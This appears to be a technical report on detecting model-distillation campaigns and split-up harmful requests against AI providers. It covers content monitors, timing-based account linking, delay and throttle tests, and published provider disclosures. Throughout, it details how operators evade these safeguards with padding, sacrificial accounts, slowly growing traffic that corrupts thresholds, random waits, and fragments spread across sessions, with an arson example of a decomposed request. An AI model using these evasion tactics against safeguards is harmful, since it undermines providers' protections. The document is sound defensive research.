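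To set the alarm threshold, the monitor calculates the same score for whole past weeks, comparing each with the four weeks before it, and takes the 99th percentile. These should be real weeks, because creating artificial "normal" weeks by shuffling requests or accounts destroys the homework groups and company scripts that the threshold has to allow for. The threshold also needs updating, since thresholds set from the early weeks of the data produced alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, against a target of 1%.

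### The test on 17 unseen weeks

Khilar chose all these details after seeing results on the same 24 weeks of data, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Khilar therefore froze the monitor before running the final test on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The test used the 31 preceding weeks only as history.

The test covered three ways of selecting the suspected group. The first uses the plain matrix C, and the second uses the hollowed matrix. The third, multi-outlier selection, also uses the hollowed matrix but examines up to 20 joint patterns and keeps the highest score. Each campaign again had 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 requests a week.

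| Traffic added to the week | Plain matrix | Hollowed matrix | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same, half natural prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts, half of them on mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

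All three versions catch a campaign that works through a dataset without padding, which single-account monitors almost always miss. Padding defeats the plain matrix and multi-outlier selection, whose threshold has to be high enough to allow for the highest-scoring of 20 benign groups. The hollowed matrix caught 50–57% of padded campaigns in three repetitions, 89% with a different embedding model, and 96% when the monitor examined all of a week's accounts with at least five requests.

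The false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks in the table. The monitor examined many samples of accounts from each week, but samples from the same week are not independent, and only two or three of the 17 weeks produced any false alarms. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the false-alarm rate they aim for.

The monitor also works only for campaigns with a narrow topic. In the development weeks, the plain matrix caught most mathematics campaigns and 62% of programming campaigns, but only 1% of campaigns that used Alpaca, a dataset of varied everyday instructions.

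Operators can choose which accounts a monitor flags. When five "sacrificial" accounts sent the most distinctive requests, the plain matrix flagged those five and none of the other 45. Banning them would have done little damage to the campaign. The hollowed matrix still flagged 49–59% of the other 45, because an account's influence on it doesn't depend on how extreme the account's requests are.

Evading the monitor can also make a campaign less useful. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 answers from each kind of campaign. Before training, the model solved only 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. The dataset campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, the padded one by 7.6, and the one built from real users' prompts by 2.2. The best campaign that no detector caught raised it by 4.4 points. But a slightly larger model that already had some of the skill gained 9.8 points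 from just 100 answers, and padding did not reduce its gain. Evasion therefore seems to make a campaign less useful mainly when the operator's model has to learn something new.

### Benchmark runs and small campaigns

A legitimate customer who tests a model on a standard set of mathematics problems sets off the alarm about as often as a distiller does, because both produce the coordinated shift toward an unusual topic that the monitor detects. Hollowing helps if the customer uses three accounts but not if they use ten. Benchmarks that cover many subjects set off the alarm less often, in only 2–7% of weeks in the development data. An alarm is therefore a reason for a person to review the accounts, and the reviewer will need other information to distinguish an evaluation team from a campaign.

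Small shares are a more serious obstacle to using the monitor at a large provider. Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or less, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%.

To find out what goes wrong, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000. As the campaign's share fell from 20% to 0.5%, detection with the plain matrix fell from 100% to zero. But when Khilar gave the scoring step the true list of campaign accounts, they scored above the threshold at every population size. The campaign was still distinctive, but the monitor selected other groups.

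Multi-outlier selection largely fixed this for unpadded campaigns, catching 93–100% of them even among 10,000 accounts, but the threshold was chosen with knowledge of the test data. With thresholds that a provider could set in practice, the false alarm rate was at least 5%. The test population also mixed accounts from different weeks, which broke up groups such as students with a common deadline, so a real population of that size would probably be harder. The method is more promising when the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts and only needs to find similar ones.

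### How gradual change corrupts the thresholds

Recent traffic keeps the thresholds up to date, but it also lets an operator influence them. If a campaign starts small and grows over several weeks, its own requests become part of the history that defines normal traffic. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily through the eight weeks before the test:

| Selection | Campaign starts suddenly | Campaign grows over eight weeks |
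|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix | 80% caught | 2% |
| Hollowed matrix | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-outlier | 89% | 0% |

A longer history does not solve the problem, because the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores. High scores from the campaign can set the threshold once they make up more than 1% of the history, and eight weeks is more than 1% of any history shorter than about 15 years.

Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of old traffic and old thresholds beside the current ones. In the development weeks, using a frozen reference with the plain matrix raised detection of a growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%. Some increase in false alarms seems unavoidable, because a reference that excludes recent weeks doesn't account for harmless changes in what people ask. A sudden divergence between the old and current thresholds is at least worth investigating.

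### Testing a window of traffic

A simpler approach ignores accounts and asks whether a batch of requests as a whole looks normal. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, take a window of 1,500 requests, which may come from one user or many, and compare their embeddings with those of past benign requests. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

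MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the past requests − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same distribution, the value is close to zero. To set the threshold without examples of attacks, the provider compares pairs of benign batches to learn how much the value varies by chance, then uses the 95th percentile.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack requests and normal requests, with attacks from four published methods for copying models. The false-alarm rate was 0.3%, and detection depended on the attack's share of the window:

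| Attack requests in the window | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false-alarm rate is well below the 5% expected from a 95th-percentile threshold, probably because the detector averages each window's score over 20 benign batches, and these averages vary less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With one batch, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%.

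The detector works much better on larger windows. In tests on five of the combinations, it caught 74% of 1,500-request windows with a 5% attack share, but only 1% of 100-request windows with the same share. Attacks are also harder to detect when their text resembles normal traffic. For one attack that used Wikipedia text against a language-understanding task, the detector caught only 11% of windows with a 5% attack share.

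Most of the normal requests came from standard datasets, such as film reviews or news articles. The test windows came from the same datasets as the reference, so normal traffic never changed over time. When Khilar applied the method to whole weeks of WildChat, it caught 60% of the mathematics campaigns, but its false-alarm rate was 11.6% against a target of 1%. The WildChat results are a better estimate of what a provider should expect without further work on the thresholds.

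Contaminated history is a problem here too. When attack requests made up 5% of the supposedly benign reference, detection of windows with a 5% attack share fell to 0.3% because those windows now matched the reference. False alarms rose to 63% because clean windows now looked abnormal.

Even a correct alarm does not identify the accounts responsible. A provider could use the test as a first check, since it takes little compute, and then compare accounts with each other using only the traffic in a suspicious window.

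### Fragments that do not resemble one another

All the methods so far rely on a campaign sending many requests on similar subjects, but a decomposition attack may consist of only a few requests on different subjects. For example, someone who plans to burn down a house for the insurance money might ask separately about overloaded circuits, old wiring and the thermal properties of electrical cords. Each question is ordinary, and their embeddings may be no closer to each other than those of random questions about electricity.

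Sending the fragments in separate sessions can help an attacker further. *Magnet* (2026) compares requests sent in one message, over several messages and across independent sessions. Refusals became a less common reason for failure as the requests were spread further apart, although for some models splitting the task made little difference to the overall success rate. *FragBench* (2026) provides test cases for cyberattacks of this kind and includes an attack only if its combined fragments work in an isolated test environment. Its detector looks for fragments that tend to occur together across sessions.

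Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, address the hardest version of the problem, in which the provider has no reliable accounts, sessions or addresses and sees only a stream of anonymous requests. Their system trains an embedding model to place fragments of the same harmful task close together, even when they concern different subjects. For a harmful fragment i, training minimises

Lᵢ = −average over p of log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / sum over j ≠ i of exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

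Here z is a request's embedding, p runs over the other fragments of the same task, j runs over every other request in the training batch, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when a fragment is much closer to the rest of its own task than to anything else. Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j. Training therefore pushes harmful fragments away from harmless requests but never pulls harmless requests together, since doing so would create false clusters.

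The training data also includes the original harmful request for each task. Two fragments may have little in common, but each shares something with the full request, so training moves both toward it.

When a new request arrives, TwinGate makes two checks:

1. An ordinary embedding model looks for a near-duplicate among earlier requests. If there is one, the new request receives the same decision as the old one.
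2. Otherwise, the specially trained model looks for the closest earlier request in its own space. If the two are close enough, TwinGate blocks the new request.

The first check prevents a harmless question from triggering the second just because many people ask it. The first fragment of an attack normally gets through because there is nothing earlier to match. On average, the first block came at position 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one reduced the share of attacks caught from 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

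### How well TwinGate works

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests. It contains about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests, fragments of about 250,000 harmless tasks, and fragments of 8,681 harmful tasks. The same three models split the harmless and harmful tasks, so the detector could not succeed just by recognising a splitter's writing style. All fragments of a task went into the same set (training, validation or test), so the test tasks were new to the detector.

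TwinGate blocked at least one fragment of more than 76% of the harmful tasks, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests had a false-alarm rate above 10%, nearly 100 times TwinGate's at the same level of detection. Replacing the specially trained model with a larger off-the-shelf one made the results much worse, which suggests that plain similarity is not enough to detect these tasks.

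At a large provider, even a 0.2% false-positive rate can block many harmless requests. If a million harmless requests and 100 decomposition attacks arrived in a day, TwinGate would interrupt about 76 of the attacks and block up to 2,000 harmless requests, or up to about 26 for every attack interrupted.

An attacker can retry after a fragment is blocked, so Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against an automated attacker that did so. The attacker's success rate fell from 99% without a defence to 9% with TwinGate. Each failed attempt helped the defence by adding another request for later fragments to match. Rephrasing every fragment raised the success rate to 16%, and an attacker with a full copy of the detector reached 18%.

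These results are impressive for a system without account information, but the harmless requests in the test came from general collections of instructions. Those collections probably include few requests from people such as fire investigators or toxicologists, whose legitimate questions overlap with harmful tasks. If two fire investigators ask about wiring on the same day, the system could link their requests as parts of one arson plan. The false-alarm rate for such users may be far above 0.2%.

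Memory also limits how far back a provider can compare requests. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory holds the embeddings of about 6 million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. An attacker could wait longer than that between fragments. TwinGate can merge similar old requests to save space, and it performed well with storage for only a quarter of the traffic. That would extend the period to nearly seven hours, but a provider that wants to cover days or weeks still needs many more processors. The provider also has to keep a record derived from every customer's requests, which some customers' contracts may forbid.

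TwinGate and the traffic-window test both work without knowing who sent a request, but each would miss most of what the other detects. Liu and colleagues' traffic-window test missed two in five attacks when attack requests made up about 5% of the traffic, and seven fragments of a harmful task in a window of 1,500 requests make up only about 0.5%. TwinGate is trained on harmful tasks, so it is unlikely to block a distiller's mathematics problems. A provider concerned about both distillation and split-up harmful tasks would need both kinds of detector.

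*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a related method that retrieves earlier queries with the same underlying goal and classifies them together. It presents the method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence, partly because attackers could spread fragments across accounts or add unrelated queries.

A shared goal also does not prove that accounts have the same operator. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares a cluster of requests from one group that pools its answers with the same visible requests from several independent users. The provider's records are identical in both cases. The provider can still refuse the next fragment, but it would need evidence from outside the text before treating the accounts as one operator's.

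## Finding and confirming the rest of a campaign from a few known accounts

Blind searches often fail because a campaign has to stand out from every other pattern in a provider's traffic. The search is easier if a content alarm or a shared bank card has already led the provider to a few of the campaign's accounts. The provider can then use these confirmed accounts as a seed and rank all other accounts by how closely they match it.

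### What a seed changes

In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, 50 of them under one operator, the odds that a random pair shares that operator are about 1 to 4 million. Once the provider has confirmed one of the 50, the odds that a randomly chosen other account belongs to the same operator are about 1 to 2,000.

Weak signals then become much more useful. With the same invented values as before, about 24 of the operator's other 49 accounts would share the confirmed account's exit network and send similar prompts, but only about six unrelated accounts would. The odds that an account matching on both signals is linked to the confirmed one are therefore about 4 to 1, compared with 1 to 500 for a random pair that matches on both.

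The provider can also use the confirmed accounts to choose which signals to search by. If those accounts have different payment cards but similar request timing, the provider can ignore cards and search by timing. When a search starts without confirmed accounts, the provider has no known members of the campaign to test a signal on.

Starting from a seed also avoids many harmless pools. A blind timing search finds any company or reseller that rotates its keys, but a search from accounts flagged for distillation finds such a pool only if it resembles those accounts. But the result depends entirely on the seed. In Khilar's tests, a search starting from two of the legitimate company's keys found the rest of that company's keys more easily than searches found the rest of any campaign.

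Providers seem to have good alarms for distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes new methods that, on early evidence, reduced the data distillers collect by about 90–99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts its system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even a rate that low could put many innocent accounts in the seed. If a system flagged one in every 1,000 innocent accounts, it would flag about 100 in the example above, twice the number in the whole campaign. A person should therefore check the seed before the search begins.

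### Ranking accounts by timing

Khilar's timing method gives every account outside the seed three scores. Two of them use occupancy, the number of requests in progress. Let zⱼ(t) be the occupancy of account j at time t, after removing slow trends and scaling it to a standard deviation of 1. Let S(t) be the seed's total occupancy, also without slow trends. The scores are:

1. **Turn-taking:** minus the average of zⱼ(t) × S(t). This is high if account j tends to be busy when the seed is idle, as happens when the same workers move between them.
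2. **Hand-offs:** the number of times a request on account j starts within a second of an answer ending on the seed, or the reverse. Khilar subtracts the number expected by chance and divides by its standard deviation.
3. **Moving together:** the average of zⱼ(t) × S(t). This is high if account j is busy at the same moments as the seed.

To choose among the scores, the method removes one seed account at a time, treats it as unknown, and checks how high each score ranks it. For example, if a seed has eight accounts and the removed account usually ranks around 15th by turn-taking but around 300th by the other two scores, the method ranks all the unknown accounts by turn-taking. If the removed accounts rank no better than chance on any score, timing probably cannot identify more accounts from that campaign.

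### Results by type of dispatcher

Khilar first tried this on 703 keys from a live test server. The table shows how well the method ranked the rest of each pool, averaged over 20 random seeds. Precision at pool size is the share of correct keys among the top n in the ranking, where n is the number of keys in the pool (for example, the top 40 for a pool of 40).

| Pool | AUC, 10% seed | AUC, 20% seed | AUC, 30% seed | Precision at pool size, 20% seed |
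|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate company, random shuffle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Campaign, random shuffle | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 72% |
| Campaign, one counter per worker | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 59% |
| Campaign, least-busy routing | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 29% |
| Agents that keep one key per task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not given |

The rest of a campaign is hard to find under least-busy routing because the router mostly returns to the same key, so the keys rarely exchange work. The agents also stay on one key for a whole task, and the method ranked their keys no better than chance. When half of the seed's keys did not belong to the campaign, the AUC fell by only 0.05 to 0.15.

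Even when the AUC is high, reviewers can spend a lot of time on unrelated accounts. With an AUC of 0.97 and 663 unrelated keys, an average of about 20 unrelated keys rank above each campaign key, which helps explain why precision is only 72%. With 100,000 unrelated accounts, the same AUC would put an average of 3,000 above each campaign account. A large provider would need to reduce the number of candidates with another signal, for example by ranking only accounts that use the same model.

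Khilar planned this first analysis after the run, then froze the method for a second test with 742 keys, two copies of the model and a quota on each key. With a 20% seed and 20 minutes of data, the method reached an AUC of 0.92–0.95 for the shuffling campaign and 1.00 for the company. It also did well on two new dispatchers, one that chose each key from a hash of the task's identifier (0.94) and one that sent every request on two keys and kept the first answer (0.98). It did worse on pools that held a key until the server refused it (0.79–0.81) or for 60 seconds (0.64–0.74).

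The pools that did well in the second test also did well when Khilar added simulated versions of them to the Chutes traffic, with AUCs of 0.94–1.00 after 20 minutes.

On the test server, shared counters had an AUC of only 0.72, because the correlations with near and distant keys partly cancel out when the seed is spread around the ring. In one hour of Chutes traffic, their AUC was 0.91–0.97, but random waits of up to two seconds reduced it to 0.69. If a blind search recovers the whole ring, the order of its keys may show which one the operator will use next after a ban.

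The size of the pool probably matters too, and Khilar tested pools of at most 40 keys. Suppose every key's occupancy varies equally. The definition of the occupancy ratio R then gives the average correlation between two of a pool's M keys:

average correlation = −(1 − R) / (M − 1)

With R at 0.1, this is −0.1 for ten keys, −0.023 for 40 and −0.0009 for 1,000. The company's pool had only ten keys, which may be why it was so easy to complete. A larger pool also provides a larger seed, which partly offsets the weaker correlation. With a 20% seed, the correlation between a hidden key and the seed's total is about −0.07 for 40 keys and −0.014 for 1,000. Chance correlations shrink with the square root of the observation time, so the 1,000-key pool would need about 25 times as much data, or roughly eight hours instead of 20 minutes. This rough estimate suggests that the quick results for 40 keys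 will not carry over to pools of thousands that share one dispatcher.

A provider can still run the search on stored timestamps after banning the seed, but it can only find hidden accounts that were active at the same time as the seed. Replacement accounts that start after the ban never overlap with the seed, so finding them by timing requires at least one active account that the provider has already linked to the campaign.

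### Expanding a seed by content

Content can extend a set of known accounts in a similar way. For each pair of accounts, the hollowed matrix in Khilar's query-only monitor measures how closely their departures from normal traffic align. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar added the 50 accounts most correlated with them. The combined set contained 96–100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts.

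Without a seed, the same matrix did much worse. In populations of 2,500 or more, the group with the strongest joint pattern contained none of the campaign's accounts, even though the campaign's accounts had an average correlation of about 0.6 with one another. Among 10,000 accounts, the campaign's pattern ranked fourth. With a seed, the provider already knows which pattern to look for, so the campaign's pattern does not have to rank first.

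The result is less precise than it sounds. The campaign had 50 accounts, so a 30% seed left 35 to find. If Khilar added 50 accounts to the seed, at least 15 were unrelated. Khilar also used thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test data and assumed the campaign's size was known. A real provider would have to guess how many accounts to add, and a guess of 500 would add at least 465 unrelated ones.

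The seed accounts can help a provider decide how far down the ranking to review. If ten of them are held out of the seed and nine rank in the top 80, reviewing the top 80 might find about 90% of the campaign's remaining accounts. This works only if the seed accounts are typical of the campaign. Accounts flagged for their content probably have the campaign's most distinctive prompts, so they would make the rest look easier to find by content than they are. They are a better guide to how easily the rest can be found by timing, which need not depend on how distinctive each account's prompts are.

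### Combining timing and content

The two methods complement each other because a content alarm usually identifies part of a campaign, and timing can then rank the remaining accounts. Khilar's content monitor flagged 12–31% of a campaign's accounts, a range that includes the 20% seed used in the timing tests. Timing can also find accounts that the operator bought or stole separately, as long as the same program uses them.

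Khilar compared the two methods on four kinds of campaign. Each campaign's value is the number of percentage points that 3,000 of its answers added to a small model's mathematics score.

| Prompts | Value | Dispatcher | Weeks caught by content | What timing adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics dataset | 10.4 | Any | 100% | Not needed | Content catches it |
| Dataset, half natural prompts | 7.6 | Shared counter | 57% | Blind search finds it | Timing catches it |
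| Dataset, half natural prompts | 7.6 | Random shuffle | 57% | Extends a seed | Both are needed |
| Real users' prompts, half on mathematics | 2.2 | Shared counter | 4% | Blind search finds it | Only timing catches it |
| Real users' prompts, half on mathematics | 2.2 | Random shuffle | 4% | Has no seed to extend | It escapes |
| Problems rewritten in users' voices | 4.4 | One key per worker, or steady open loop | About 0% | Nothing | It escapes |

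The padded campaign with a random shuffle most clearly shows the benefit of starting from a few known accounts. Content signals identify a few of its accounts in 57% of weeks, and the rest can then be ranked by timing. The campaign built from real users' prompts goes undetected when it uses a shuffle, because content signals almost never identify any accounts to start from. A shared payment card could identify some instead, and timing might then reveal most of the others.

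The table is partly hypothetical because Khilar measured the content results on WildChat and the timing results on a test server, rather than testing each campaign with both methods at once. The blind searches are the least certain part because they failed to find similar simulated rings in the Chutes traffic. A provider with traffic like Chutes's could therefore also miss the fourth campaign in the table.

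Spreading requests across keys to avoid a content alarm can also make timing more informative. In the earlier example, an operator who sends 10,000 slightly suspicious requests needs 12 keys to keep each key below the alarm threshold. With only four workers, at least eight keys must receive their first request from a worker that started on another key. In a closed loop, each of these moves leaves a hand-off in the timestamps, although a single hand-off is weak evidence. An operator who can run 12 workers at once can give each its own key and leave no hand-offs, so the trade-off mainly affects operators who cannot run many workers at once.

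### Adding random delays

A ranking shows which accounts resemble the seed, but common causes such as deadlines or a slow server can produce the same resemblance. A provider can test a suspected link by changing something on one set of accounts and checking whether the other accounts respond. Khilar's random-delay test works as follows:

1. The provider divides the suspected accounts into two sets, A and B.
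2. For each answer on an account in A, it makes a secret coin toss. On heads, it delays the end of the answer by, for example, 150 milliseconds.
3. It measures how long after the model finished the next requests started on accounts in B, counting only those within one second.
4. It subtracts the average time after tails from the average time after heads.

If one worker uses both sets of accounts, it must wait for each answer to end before sending its next request, so that request arrives later when the coin lands heads and the answer is delayed. The timing of requests from unrelated customers does not depend on the coin. The expected difference in arrival time between heads and tails is therefore the delay multiplied by the share of counted requests that come from the same worker.

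If half of them do, a delay of 150 milliseconds produces an average difference of 75 milliseconds. Individual times vary by about 200 milliseconds, so a handful of answers are too few to show the difference reliably, but averaging over more answers reduces the noise. By Khilar's formula, about 475 answers are enough to put the difference four standard deviations above zero.

The coin tosses make the p-value valid. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the accounts are unrelated. Calculating it normally requires a model of ordinary traffic, which changes all the time, but here the provider can use the known probabilities of the coin tosses instead. If the accounts in B are unrelated to those in A, their requests would have arrived at the same times whatever the coin showed. The provider can therefore keep the recorded traffic, replace the real tosses with new random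 ones thousands of times, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Shared deadlines and busy evenings do not invalidate the test because they do not depend on the coin. The provider must choose the accounts before the tosses, using earlier data.

In two live tests, the delays linked the two halves of every pool whose workers moved freely between keys and did not add random waits. The p-value was 0.0005 each time, the smallest possible with the number of redraws Khilar used. Across three runs, none of 146 groups of simulated ordinary users had a p-value below 0.01. A relay that chose keys at random should not react to the delays, but it showed an effect in one version of the test. The effect did not recur in two later runs, and Khilar does not explain it.

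An operator's software can detect a delay before the final piece of an answer, because a gap of 150 milliseconds stands out from the usual 25 or so, and could then subtract the delay before sending the next request. So Khilar also tried spreading the delay over the whole answer, at about 1.5 milliseconds per token. A client could then guess the result of the coin flip only slightly better than chance, and the test still detected pools that moved to a new key with every request.

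Random waits defeat the test more easily than they defeat ring detection. With waits of up to two seconds, the effect disappeared in a 36-minute run. Khilar calculates that a better time window would detect it after about 39 minutes, but that waits of up to 15 seconds would increase this to 19 hours. Waits of up to two seconds reduce each worker's output by 25%, which the operator can make up by running more workers. The test also finds no link if each worker keeps its own key or if a relay sends requests without waiting for answers.

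A person reading the answers would hardly notice the delays. Delaying half of all answers by 150 milliseconds added an average of 76 milliseconds per answer, and on a busy server the median answer took 5.76 seconds instead of 5.69. For a script that sends thousands of requests in sequence, the delays would add up. Khilar recommends delaying answers only for accounts already under suspicion, so most customers would not be affected.

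### Throttling a suspected group

In a random-throttle test, the provider slows a suspected group of accounts and checks whether work moves to others. Before the test, the provider chooses the group to throttle, a separate set of accounts to watch, and a series of time blocks, then randomly selects the blocks in which to throttle the group. If the watched accounts send relevant requests more often during or just after those blocks than at other times, the operator may be moving work to them.

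The p-value is valid for the same reason as in the delay test. If the watched accounts are unrelated to the throttled ones, their traffic would have been the same under any schedule. The provider can therefore calculate the increase for every schedule it might have drawn and count how many give an increase at least as large as the one observed. With 12 blocks there are 4,094 schedules, excluding the two that throttle every block or none.

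With six blocks, the test has only 62 possible schedules, so its p-value cannot fall below 1.6%. A p-value of 1% or less requires at least seven blocks, which take seven weeks if each lasts a week. Shorter blocks would make the test faster, but if the operator moves work slowly, more of it would arrive in a later block.

Khilar simulated the test on WildChat with 12 weekly blocks, a campaign of 50 accounts and populations of up to 10,000. The watched set was the 50 accounts whose content most resembled the throttled group's. When the throttled group contained about half of the campaign and the operator moved its work in the same week or the next, the test detected it in every run. An operator that dropped the work instead avoided detection but lost 40% of its output. In 120 runs with no response to throttling, the test gave one false positive at the 1% level. The test cannot work if the throttled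 group contains the whole campaign, as happened in the population of 10,000, because there are no other accounts for the work to move to.

Throttling harms ordinary users far more than small delays do. Khilar's monitor also flagged legitimate accounts. At the error rates measured in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, the provider would throttle about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. Those accounts would get worse service in about half the weeks over three months.

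A provider that already enforces quotas can get a quicker indication that keys belong to the same pool, without further affecting users. On the test server, when the provider refused a request because a key had reached its limit, another key from the same pool often started within 0.3 seconds. For dispatchers that change keys after a refusal, the number of such starts was 20 to 55 standard deviations above the expected number. The provider does not randomize the timing of these refusals, so this evidence depends on a good estimate of the normal request rate.

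Legitimate teams also move work to other keys when some slow down or stop working, a practice called failover. Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts that shared a queue of work, with half in the throttled group. The test was positive in 82–98% of runs because the accounts did share work, which is all the test can detect. The delay test likewise linked the legitimate company's keys as clearly as a campaign's.

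Khilar found the same problem in a third experiment, which used content signals. In a simple simulation, the provider ended each answer by suggesting one of four equivalent follow-up questions at random, then checked whether other accounts asked the suggested questions. When a campaign used 10% of the suggestions, the test detected it within four weeks in 62% of runs. The detection rate was also 62% for a legitimate team that shared its answers, and zero for a campaign with fixed prompts.

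A positive throttle test, where work moves to other accounts when the provider slows one down, may therefore hardly change the odds of abuse. Suppose a provider suspects 11 groups, one a campaign and ten legitimate teams with failover. If the campaign and nine of the teams test positive, the odds that a positive group is the campaign improve only from 1:10 to 1:9. The test is more useful when the alternative explanation is coincidence. Students doing the same assignment may send similar requests, but they don't normally move their work to other students' accounts when throttled.

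## How providers linked accounts in reported campaigns

Providers publish little about how they link accounts. The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic, which described two sets of distillation campaigns in 2026, and OpenAI described another in September. Both companies name some of the signals they used and usually give total requests and accounts, so readers can estimate the average number of requests per account.

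### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed all three campaigns "with high confidence", using matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs in the operators' infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The details differ by campaign:

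| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

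Shared payment methods and coordinated timing link accounts to each other, while metadata that matches an employee's profile links accounts to a company. Anthropic describes the first kind of evidence in detail only for DeepSeek, whose campaign produced about 1% of the exchanges. For the other two campaigns, it explains how it identified the company but says little about how it linked the accounts to each other. It may have used the metadata for both, since accounts that all carry traces of one team need no further link. Anthropic does not define "request metadata", so outsiders can't tell how easily an operator could remove it.

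Moonshot's campaign used hundreds of accounts of different types across several access routes, and Anthropic says this variety made the coordination harder to detect. Even across 1,000 accounts, the campaign's roughly 3.4 million exchanges would average 3,400 per account.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Accounts that react to the same event on the same day may share an operator, but many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, so this timing would be weak evidence without the other signals.

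Bans did not end the activity, because the proxy services that carried much of it replaced each banned account with a new one. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 24,000 accounts include the mixed-traffic proxy network of more than 20,000. If they do, one reseller supplied most of the accounts, and the total mainly reflects the size of that reseller's business and only loosely the size of the three campaigns.

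### The campaigns in Anthropic's September report

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. In the largest, Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. A fixed prompt is about the easiest content signal to use, because the provider can search for the exact text without embeddings. The search also works when the operator moves the same software to new accounts. When Alibaba shifted to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, the prompt could have linked the two pools even though the accounts had separate emails and cards. Anthropic does not say whether it found the second pool this way.

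The often-repeated figure of 3,500 accounts refers to the campaign's peak, when Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The whole campaign used more accounts than that, since the first pool alone had nearly 5,000.

Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. It sent reasoning it had captured from Claude back through Claude to clean it up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through this cleaning program. A count this exact suggests that Anthropic could identify each of the program's requests, probably by their wording.

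Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations to Claude in more than 400,000 requests over 20 days. Most of the traffic began just as a free trial of Xiaomi's model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to gather conversations to replay. As with MiniMax's product plans, the timing supports attributing the traffic to a company but does little to show which accounts belong to it.

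Anthropic also knows details that would be hard to learn from bulk traffic, such as how DeepSeek tagged its own users' requests before forwarding some of them to Claude. One likely source is the companies' use of Claude for ordinary programming. Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Programming sessions often contain file names, internal addresses and comments that identify the programmer's employer. Anthropic doesn't say that it relied on these sessions, but if it did, a company that kept its programmers off Claude would be much harder to identify.

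Proxy services create so many accounts that Anthropic tries to attribute their suspicious activity to a specific organisation instead of banning the accounts individually. This allows it to act against everything the organisation uses. Attribution is harder than linking accounts, because Anthropic has to establish who is behind them as well as that they are related. Anthropic does not explain how much evidence it requires, or whether suspected accounts keep working while it investigates.

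The Free Press Journal, citing another newspaper, reports that Anthropic monitors the time zones of users' computers. A proxy changes the IP address a provider sees but not necessarily the computer's clock settings. China and Singapore keep the same time, so the hour alone would not distinguish users in the two countries, but the name of the time zone would if the customer's software sends it.

### Which campaigns would volume alone expose?

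Dividing requests by accounts suggests which campaigns a simple volume limit could have caught, though the results are approximate because several of the totals are minimums. The last row comes from the campaign OpenAI reported, described below.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |
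| Zhipu's cleaning program | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Extraction requests to OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |

A limit of 100 requests a day would have flagged the average account only in the first two campaigns. It would also flag many honest customers, because one developer with a coding agent can send several hundred requests in a day. In the Alibaba and Zhipu campaigns, volume would have been a reason to look at the accounts, and the repeated prompts could then have confirmed the suspicion.

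Zhipu's figure depends on which requests Anthropic counts. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days. If the 273 accounts produced all of them, each account averaged about 1,100 a day.

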